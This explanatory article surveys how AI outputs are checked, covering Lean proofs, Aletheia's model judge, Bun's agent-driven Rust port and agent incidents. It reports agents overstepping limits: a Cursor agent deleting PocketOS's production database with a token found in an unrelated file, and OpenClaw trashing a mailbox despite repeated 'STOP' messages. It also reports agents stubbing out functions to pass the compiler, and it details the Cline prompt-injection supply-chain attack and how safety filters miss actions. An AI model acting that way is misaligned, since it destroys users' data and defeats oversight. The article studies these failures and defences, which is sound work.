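Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that this statement expresses the original question. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is an example of how much the wording can matter.

A polytope is a shape with flat sides, in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between the two corners that are furthest apart. Hirsch conjectured that a polytope with *f* sides in *d* dimensions has a diameter of at most *f* − *d*. A cube has 6 sides in 3 dimensions, so the limit is 3, and its opposite corners are 3 edges apart.

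The mathematician Francisco Santos disproved the Hirsch conjecture in 2012 with a counterexample. Allamigeon, Canu and Strub (2023), in *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture*, verified a related counterexample by computing its edges and diameter inside the proof assistant Coq. A weaker conjecture, which allows the limit to be any polynomial in *f* and *d*, such as *f*²*d*, was still open in early 2026, according to *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026).

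In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of that weaker conjecture, and the proof passed Lean, as Sophie Huiberts reported that month in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* and Gil Kalai in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...*. A single polytope could not have been enough, because some polynomial is always large enough to cover its diameter. The disproof has to establish that

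for every polynomial *q*, there is a polytope with diameter greater than *q*(*f*, *d*).

Similar statements can mean very different things. "There is a polytope with diameter greater than *f* − *d*" is only Santos's earlier result. "For every polytope, there is a polynomial *q* such that the polytope's diameter is at most *q*(*f*, *d*)" is trivially true, because each polytope can have its own polynomial. Lean would accept a correct proof of any of the three.

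Someone therefore has to read the final statement and the definitions behind it. This usually takes much less work than reading the proof, but familiar notation can mislead. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI stated that its AI system produced the mathematical arguments for its ten August results, and that its staff helped formalise the proofs and are responsible for their correctness.

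### Aletheia: a model as the proof checker

Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia (2026) generates, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. It doesn't need a formal statement, so it can work in areas where Lean's library lacks the necessary definitions. But its checker is also a model, which can accept a false lemma that sounds right. Revising a proof until the checker accepts it may also favour mistakes that the checker can't detect.

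DeepMind researchers ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open, and human experts then assessed answers that had passed its own screening. *From Solvers to Research* gives a final count of 13 problems, including five with solutions that appeared to be new and eight for which Aletheia had found solutions already in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts only four problems as solved autonomously.

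One cannot tell from the 13 successes how many wrong answers passed the screening, but even a fairly accurate judge would pass many to the experts. Suppose, for illustration, that Aletheia had proposed an answer to every problem, 13 of them correct, and that its judge accepted all the correct answers and 10% of the 687 wrong ones. The experts would then receive 13 correct answers and about 69 wrong ones, so 84% of the accepted answers would be wrong. The harder the problems, the more the value of an accepted answer depends on how rarely the judge accepts a wrong one.

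Expert review has limits too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions to another set of research problems, which suggests that the assessors did not always agree. Lean can check whether a formal proof is valid but not whether the result is new, so the eight solutions from the literature could all have passed.

### A test suite as the checker: Bun's move to Rust

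Most software has no formal statement of what it should do, but it may have a large test suite. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the agents converted 535,496 lines in 11 days, with up to about 64 working at once. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so this account is not independent.

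Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. Willison (2026) considers this crucial to the project. Like the number matcher in the financial chain, the tests compared results with correct answers, and a full run made more than a million of these comparisons.

For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for bugs and another applied their suggestions. The reviewers saw only the proposed change, not the first agent's reasoning. The first automatic check was Rust's compiler, which reported about 16,000 errors. An agent can easily make code compile without making it work, and some did so by replacing faulty functions with stubs. Sumner stopped this by telling reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

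#### What the tests and reviewers caught

In the first full test run, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed, and on May 14 every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. The agents had not skipped or deleted any tests, and Sumner manually confirmed that the tests were running.

Some test failures were false alarms. One test expected an error when Bun read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The test failed because the Rust version used less memory for each level and could read the file.

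The reviewing agents caught errors that had passed the compiler. In one case, plausible-looking new code called a library to close a communication channel. The library does this a moment later, but Rust would already have freed the channel's memory. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time, which can crash a program.

#### What they missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, features that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. All 19 had been fixed. More may have emerged since, because the first full release was still in preview then.

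Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In Bun's Zig code, an assertion (a test inside the program) also added a file to a list. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, so those builds never added the file. The feature worked in debug builds but failed for some users of the released program.

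In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original code used up to 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. A test with a few thousand files would pass on both versions, but some real projects exceeded the new limit. A formal proof can cover every input that its statement includes, rather than only the examples chosen for a test suite.

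#### What people reviewed

The change added more than a million lines, too many for one person to read closely in 11 days. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, read the resulting guides, and tested the process on three files first. During the port, Sumner monitored the agents' output, compared much of the code side by side with the original, and checked that the reviewing agents were finding real differences between the versions. When the agents repeated a mistake, Sumner usually changed their instructions instead of fixing each instance by hand. Sumner also tried out the finished program before merging it.

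Bun's team kept checking the code after the merge. They did 11 rounds of security review with an AI tool and set up automated tests that feed unusual inputs to the parsers, the parts of Bun that read code and data files. By July, these tests had run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. Claude writes each fix and a way to reproduce the bug, and people review the fix before it goes into Bun.

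## Destructive actions: a deleted database and a deleted mailbox

Bun's tests could reject faulty code before the new version reached users. When an agent deletes live data, there is no similar chance to catch a mistake unless someone has built one in. In two incidents in early 2026, an agent started on a harmless task and then deleted things nobody had asked it to delete. One deletion followed an unchecked assumption, and the other a faulty summary.

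### The PocketOS database

PocketOS is a startup whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published an account the next day. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, responded for Railway, the company that hosted the database. Their accounts give the following chain:

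1. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, which PocketOS used for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details it had were not the right ones.
3. It chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a storage disk), apparently assuming that the volume belonged only to staging.
4. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole Railway account.
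5. It sent one deletion request, with the token and the volume's ID, to Railway's API, the interface that lets programs control the service.
6. The API deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation.

Crane puts the time at nine seconds. The request is well established, because Crane and Abdelwahab quote the same command. The assumption in step 3 is less certain, because it comes from the agent's own explanation. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this reply a confession. It fits the facts, but the model generated it after the event, and a model can write a plausible reason for an action whatever actually led to it.

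The two accounts differ on tokens and backups. Crane says every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but concedes that Railway did not make it obvious which one to choose. Crane also says Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, which left PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. But Railway also kept disaster backups offsite, and Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all the data.

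Some later reports get basic facts wrong. Mallett (2026) says in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model. Smith (2026) says in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, but the token and the request were both for Railway.

### Where the chain could have broken

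| Link in the chain | Safeguard | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent assumes the volume is only for staging | A program looks up what uses the volume before any deletion | Exposes the mistake |
| The agent finds a token in an unrelated file | Tokens stored where the agent can't read them | Leaves the agent unable to send the request |
| The token covers the whole account | A token limited to staging, or to managing domains | Makes Railway reject the request |
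| The API asks for no confirmation | Approval by a person, through a channel the agent can't use | Stops the deletion if the person reads the request |
| The deletion is immediate | A delay during which the owner can cancel | Makes the deletion reversible |
| The usable backups go with the volume | Recent backups in a separate place | Limits the loss to changes since the last backup |

Most of the token types that Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works but not what it can do there. So if PocketOS needed the token for its production domains, a token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

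The confirmation also has to be outside the agent's control. Crane suggests having the user approve by text message or email, or type the volume's name. Typing the name is the weakest of these, because an agent can do it too.

Delaying deletion can protect data even if no one recognises the error beforehand. Railway already had a 48-hour delay for volumes deleted through its dashboard, but not for those deleted through its API. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee explained that API deletions were permanent. Railway extended the delay to the API after the PocketOS incident. Forty-eight hours would have been ample in that incident, since Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

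The delay does not cover every kind of deletion. In another support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had run a command that deleted data inside a database but left its volume in place. Someone replied that this was a very different case, because Railway's safeguards had dealt with the deletion of a whole volume. An archive of the database's changes can help with commands like this. Railway's *Point in time recovery* describes a feature that uses such an archive to recreate the database in a new service as it was at a chosen moment.

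Backups may also recover only part of what was lost. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (July 2026) reports a case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test environment, and the backups saved only some of the data.

### The OpenClaw mailbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and can use services such as email. On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, reported that it had started deleting her inbox without permission. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts. Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

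Her screenshots show the agent running commands to trash all mail older than 15 February, except items on a keep list. Over the next few minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent continued. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Nobody has established how much mail was lost. Goldman (2026) reports in the Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists an attempt to delete emails. Yue gives no count in her posts. The explanation that compaction caused the problem also comes from Yue, who did not publish the resulting summary.

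PC Gamer quotes a reply to Yue claiming that the single word "stop" would have ended the run. If so, the stop control failed because it depended on exact wording. A harness could instead provide a stop button that ends the process without involving the model.

### How a summary loses a rule

A generative sub-step writes the summary, as in the early version of Codex. *RECAP* (2026) gives an example of the instructions for such a call. The model has to write a handoff summary for another agent, covering progress, decisions, constraints and next steps. A summary that omits "ask first" can still be fluent and accurate, so the agent that reads it has no reason to suspect that a rule is missing.

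A summary can also add an instruction the user didn't give. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary listed the next step as sending the whole list, so the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. After compaction, the agent could not tell the summariser's plan from an established fact.

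#### Recreating the mailbox case

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Yue's explanation with an agent running gpt-oss-120b. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and its instructions were to suggest deletions but not delete anything until told to. The harness compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, without authorising any deletion.

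In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted mail in 30 of them afterwards. The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) in which the summary kept the rule. When the user's next message repeated the rule, the agent deleted mail in 13 sessions instead of 30.

The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five continuation messages, so they may contain far fewer than 100 independent summaries. The experiment also used a different model and mailbox from Yue's. It shows her explanation is plausible but can't confirm what happened in her case.

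#### Missing rules and long histories

Long histories can make models less accurate even without a summary, so the loss of the rule might not be the cause. Chen (2026) separated the two effects in *Governance Decay*. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then other work, and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule when it had the full history, but after compaction the models broke it in 30% of runs.

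Chen also tested one of the models, GLM-5.1, with a summary edited by hand. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted the rule and in none when Chen restored it. It also broke no rules when given a long history that had not been compacted, which suggests that the missing text caused the violations.

GLM-5.1's own summaries usually kept the rules, and agents that used them broke a rule in 7% to 13% of runs. But when GLM-5.1 received summaries written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it broke a rule in 53% of runs. Developers should therefore test the model that writes the summaries as well as the one that acts on them.

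Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for common safety rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing private data. Yue's instruction was closer to the company-specific rules, since deleting old mail is normal for an email assistant. Chen's tests used very short summaries, which probably made the losses larger. When the summary limit rose from 15 to 300 words, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%.

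#### Losses in longer coding tasks

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured how many rules the summaries of an agent's history omitted during tasks that took several hours. Agents had to recreate a program from its behaviour and documentation, under three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary instructions explicitly asked for constraints. Agents could not recover an omitted rule from the remaining history.

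Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. The GPT models also compacted many times per run in some settings, so they probably account for most of the later summaries. This may explain part of the rise in omitted rules between the first summary and the tenth.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions that users had given in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary lost 19% of them overall. It lost 6.2% of requirements for what to build, 35.9% of instructions on how to work and 36.8% of instructions on what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a feature requirement from the files it has written, but an instruction such as "don't touch this folder" may exist only in the conversation.

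For the two models with the largest context windows, task scores hardly changed when the harness compacted the history more or less often, so a developer who checks only whether the program works could miss the loss of a rule. Salle and colleagues did not find that lost rules caused cheating, because the cheating in their runs began before the first summary.

### Rules outside the summary

A harness can store rules separately and have ordinary code add them to the model's input after every compaction. In Chen's main tests, this reduced violations to zero and added only about 47 tokens. The rules still have to be identified first. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a model to extract them from the conversation, which kept more than 90% of the rules they had inserted, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries. The extractor is another generative sub-step, so it can also miss rules.

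*RECAP* keeps the original task prompt outside the summary, which protects any rule in that prompt. It might not have helped Yue, whose request to check "this inbox too" suggests she gave the instruction partway through a conversation.

A model may disobey a rule even when the rule is still in its input. In the recreated mailbox, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions after the user repeated the rule. The Cursor agent had a rule against destructive git commands, and it quoted that rule in its later explanation. A permission enforced outside the model is a stronger safeguard than a rule in its input. If Yue's harness had allowed the agent only to read mail until she approved a list, the agent could not have deleted anything, even if it forgot her instruction.

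### How well people and filters review actions

A person's approval helps only if that person notices the problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. The company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't show that users were careless, because most of the requests may well have been safe.

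A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users, but the decline still suggests that frequent prompts make people less attentive.

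Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a filter, a second model that reviews risky actions before they run. The filter receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision toward approval. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a second pass examines those more carefully. Anthropic tested the filter on 10,000 actions from ordinary internal use, 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

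| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real unwanted actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% is imprecise because it is based on only 52 real cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

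In the later test, the filter blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Anthropic sells the product, and the filter did much worse in an outside test. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it missed 81% of risky actions in 128 ambiguous scenarios about managing computer systems. Many of those actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the filter. The miss rate therefore depends heavily on how obvious the danger is and whether the action reaches the filter.

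In an incident from Anthropic's internal log that closely resembles the PocketOS case, an agent hit a login error and searched files for other tokens. Claude Code's auto mode filter is designed to block this, but the PocketOS agent ran in Cursor. In a case like Yue's, the filter would need the user's original messages, because the compacted history could be missing the same rule that the agent lost.

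Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its results suggest keeping approval requests rare, so that a request to delete a database does not arrive after 50 routine prompts.

### Why restoring an agent does not undo its actions

As with the renamed account, restoring an agent to a saved state leaves its outside actions in place. Let *A*₀ be the agent's state when the harness saves it, and *W*₀ the state of the outside world. The agent then makes a payment, which changes both:

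(*A*₀, *W*₀) → (*A*₁, *W*₁)

Restoring the agent produces (*A*₀, *W*₁), in which the payment has happened but the agent has no record of it. This combination never existed in the original run, even though the harness restored the saved state perfectly.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with a simulated bank. An agent made a transfer with a reference number, and the harness then restored the agent to its state before the transfer. The agent repeated the request with a different number, so the bank treated it as a new payment. The transfer was paid twice in all ten runs with a restoration and in none of the ten runs without one. Ten trials with one model can't give a general rate, but Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated tool calls or similar problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

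Restoring an agent can also leave something behind that nobody is tracking. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that creates a new access key but crashes before recording it. The restored agent creates a second key and manages only that one, while the first stays active.

Parts of the agent's own state can also become inconsistent with each other. Tools differ in whether they save the conversation, the project files, or the whole machine, and the coding agent Cline can restore files and conversation separately. If the files are restored to a point before a fix but the conversation still records that the fix passed its tests, the agent may submit the faulty version. As in the restored-world experiments, it would be relying on a record that doesn't match its environment.

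In the PocketOS case, returning the Cursor agent to an earlier state would not have brought back the volume. The agent would have faced the same credential mismatch, with access to the same token. Restoring the old copy of the database caused a similar problem. The copy lacked customers who had joined in the previous three months, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

To prevent repeated actions, a harness can log each outside action somewhere that restoring the agent does not affect. Before a restored agent acts, the harness checks the log and, if the action has already happened, returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action. Zheng and colleagues propose using a model to recognise requests that mean the same thing despite different reference numbers, but they have not tested this part of their design.

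A log prevents a second payment, but reversing the first takes a compensating action, such as a refund, which not every outside service offers. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

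## When the faulty output is planted: the Cline attack and the CaMeL design

The deletions at PocketOS and in Summer Yue's mailbox began with accidents. An attacker can also cause an error through prompt injection, which means placing text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. In an indirect injection, the user is honest, and the attacker puts the text in something the agent will read later, such as a web page, an email or a shared document.

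These attacks work because a model receives the user's request and the outside material as one stream of text. Willison (2025) notes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that no known method reliably makes a model follow instructions in one part of that text but not in another.

### Why planted errors are harder to stop

An accidental error may occur at a step where it does no harm, but an attacker chooses the wrong output and targets the step where it will do the most damage. The attacker can also keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of injections, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will get through.

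In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against an adaptive attacker. A language model wrote injections and revised them over six rounds, with only each one's success rate as feedback. One defence, PIGuard, is a classifier that screens outside material before the agent reads it. With the older GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard stopped all the fixed, handwritten attacks from an existing benchmark, but 28.0% of the revised attacks succeeded.

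The revised attacks also succeeded more often when the user left more of the task to outside material. Against PIGuard, they succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when it told the agent to do whatever a document said. In the second kind of task, an injection can look like ordinary content, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions has little to detect.

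### The attack on Cline

On 21 December 2025 the makers of the coding agent Cline added an automated job to their project on GitHub. Whenever a user opened an "issue" to report a problem, the job had Claude Opus 4.5 analyse the report and write a first response. The main accounts of what followed are Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and *Clinejection* (2026) by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who reported the weakness and who blogs as adnanthekhan.

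The job inserted the issue's title directly into the model's prompt, and anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. The model could run shell commands, edit files and search the web. An attacker could therefore write a title that led the model to run a program the attacker chose.

The job could read Cline's code and write to issues, but not change the code. However, it shared a cache, a store of files kept to save time, with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. A program running in the first job could replace files in the cache, and the nightly job would then load them and run the attacker's code. The nightly job had access to the publishing credentials, which also worked for ordinary releases.

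The damage would have spread through the shell and the cache, so checking the model's reply to the issue would not have stopped it. The cache was effectively a handoff between the two jobs, although nobody had designed it as one.

Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January, tried several more times to reach Cline, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program, and left the exposed one active. The next day, Khan forwarded an anonymous message from someone who claimed to have working credentials. Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

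Cline had checked the deletion on an npm management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. The page's result was much like the false success receipts in the restored-world experiments. Cline now tests whether the old credential still works instead of relying on a management page.

On 17 February someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. It differed from the previous version only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, the agent from the mailbox incident. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token.

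According to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, the security company StepSecurity estimated roughly 4,000 downloads in those eight hours. One computer can account for several downloads, so the number of affected machines is unknown. The attack did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors. The harm was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the release contained no malicious code. However, the attacker could have used the same token to publish something far more harmful.

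#### What Khan demonstrated and what the attacker did

| Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An issue title makes the model run a program | Khan reproduced this in a copy of the repository, and it worked in every attempt |
| The program replaces files in the shared cache | Khan explained how this was possible and found signs of tampering in nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February |
| An attacker obtains publishing credentials | The anonymous sender claimed to have them, and someone used one a week later |
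| An attacker publishes an unauthorised release | Cline confirmed this and compared the release's files with the previous version |
| The attacker got in through an issue title | Khan considers this the most obvious route but could not confirm it |

Cline describes the weakness and confirms that the attacker used the exposed token, but does not say how the attacker obtained it. Some later accounts treat the last row as settled. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* says only that the attacker "reportedly" did so.

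### Cascading failures

The software security organisation OWASP (2025) includes cascading failures in its list of ten major risks for agentic applications. Its announcement describes false signals that spread through automated pipelines "with escalating impact". Tenable (2025) summarises the category as an error or false signal in one agent that spreads through connected agents and does more damage as it goes. Snyk's *Cascading Failures* also includes spread through tools and workflows, and defines the category by how a fault spreads, whatever its origin. The Cline weakness fits this broader description better because it involved only one agent, and ordinary software would have spread the effects.

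PointGuard AI, which sells such safeguards, summarizes the category in *OWASP ASI08*. Its remedies include isolation, credentials issued only when needed, circuit breakers between the planner and the executor, and tamper-evident logs.

The Cline case most strongly supports isolation. If the two jobs had not shared a cache, a program started by the model could not have reached the release process by this route. Cline has since removed the cache from every job that handles publishing credentials. It also removed the AI step and decided that any replacement will have read-only access and no shell.

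The case is also a reason to use temporary credentials. Cline thought it had deleted the npm token, but someone used it eight days later. A temporary credential would probably have expired by then, although malicious code inside the release job could still have misused it during the run. Cline no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens.

After the attack, Cline could check its published versions against the source code or records of authorised releases, and it found no other unauthorised versions. But it did not act on the signs of tampering in the nightly jobs before Khan's disclosure. The incident provides little evidence about circuit breakers, which stop a system when something goes wrong. One command would have been enough to start the attack, so a breaker that waits for repeated errors would have acted too late.

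### How CaMeL handles a request to send a document

These remedies limit the damage after a model has followed an injected instruction. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) prevents such an instruction from determining the agent's actions. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in the 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. The privileged model plans the work from the user's request alone. The quarantined model reads untrusted material but can't use tools. In an example from the CaMeL paper, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes.

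1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the two details, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable, and the privileged model never sees their contents.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the document's name and an address.
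4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule that somebody wrote in advance. For example, it might allow an email only if the recipient is trusted, and otherwise ask the user.

The labels carry over to any value computed from others. If *y* is computed from *x*₁ and *x*₂, then

sources(*y*) = sources(*x*₁) ∪ sources(*x*₂)

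The address therefore has the same label as the notes, even though the quarantined model extracted it and returned it in a clean format. This record of where values came from is called provenance.

An attacker who can edit the notes might add an instruction to forward all the user's mail. This has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. The attacker could instead replace Bob's address with another. A system with two models but no labels would then send the document to the wrong person, because the program's steps are still correct. CaMeL can stop this, because the address is labeled as coming from an untrusted file and the rule requires a trusted recipient.

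But Bob's real address has the same label if it comes from the same file. The user then has to approve the email unless the address is already on a list of trusted addresses. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that these approvals are a burden and can lead to fatigue. Frequent prompts seemed to cause fatigue in the Claude Code test.

An agent built this way would have treated Cline's issue title as data and kept it from the planning model. If the plan had only been to read the issue and post a reply, a title with injected instructions could have spoiled the reply but could not have started a program.

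### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

The usual test for such defences is *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel. It measures how many tasks the agent completes and, in runs that add injections to the material the agent reads, how many attacks succeed. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo.

Later tests support the claim about security but show a large drop in completed tasks. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it reduced completed tasks more than any other defence on four of five models. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with its security rules on and off. Both versions kept the two models separate.

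| Model and rules | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, rules off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, rules on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, rules off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, rules on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The completion rates have margins of error of more than 20 percentage points because they come from only 16 tasks, each run three times. Garby and colleagues also developed a competing system, and some of their attack runs with CaMeL did not finish.

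Nearly all attacks failed even without the rules. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the program for the user's task would never use. The rules stopped the few remaining attacks, but completion rates fell by about 30 percentage points. This comparison probably understates the value of the rules, because the attacks were fixed in advance. An attacker who knew the design would try to change values, such as Bob's address, instead of adding actions.

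Two of the five successful attacks came from a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it exactly. The privileged model wrote a program that included a call to each tool and used the file's contents to choose which calls to run. The attacker could therefore control the agent's actions again, even though the privileged model had never read the file.

Separating the two models also makes the agent worse at its tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without any security rules on 112 professional tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark. CaMeL lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to process results it has not seen, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a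 result before deciding what to do with it.

### What the 2026 successors add

#### Injections that pass between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each agent uses it. In their example, an orchestrator had to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. It got the applicants' details from a database agent, whose database contained an injected instruction, and passed a summary to a notification agent.

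The first two agents handled the database text as data, so the injection did not affect their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary inside its instruction to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole message as its user's request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, but labelled data can still pass through the data channel. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks for each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

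The extension lowered success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks designed for it might still succeed.

#### Checking the whole plan first

CaMeL applies its rules as each action comes up, so it may block a program halfway through, after earlier actions have already taken effect. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check before any tool runs. Their system converts the program into a map of all the paths it could take and tests the rules on each one. For an agent that responds to computer attacks, one rule might be

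Always(the agent isolates a computer ⇒ the response team has approved it)

If any path breaks the rule, the system describes that path to the privileged model, which can then rewrite the program. The system can check rules that depend on actual values, such as whether a particular person may read a document, only when the program runs. The check before the program runs can also reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops.

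#### Gaps in the tracking

The labels are useful only if they follow every value through the whole program. Garby and colleagues found cases where CaMeL's labels were missing or wrong. For example, CaMeL labeled a variable as secret when a secret condition caused the program to change it, but not when the condition caused the program to skip the change. The unchanged value can still reveal the secret. In another case, CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted once it was inserted into a larger string.

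*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal for using the design in companies, warns that features of Python make it hard to give strong guarantees about data flow. Garby and colleagues addressed this problem by designing a small programming language for agents. They used Lean to prove that its labels restrict the flow of information as intended, except where a program explicitly overrides them.

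Their agent, Randori, uses such overrides to recover some of the lost tasks. Before seeing any outside material, its planning model can approve particular uses of untrusted data, such as paying the amount stated in a bill. With GPT-5.2 and the rules on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks. With the other two models, completion fell by 10 to 13 percentage points when the planning model could not give these approvals.

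### False values that the rules permit

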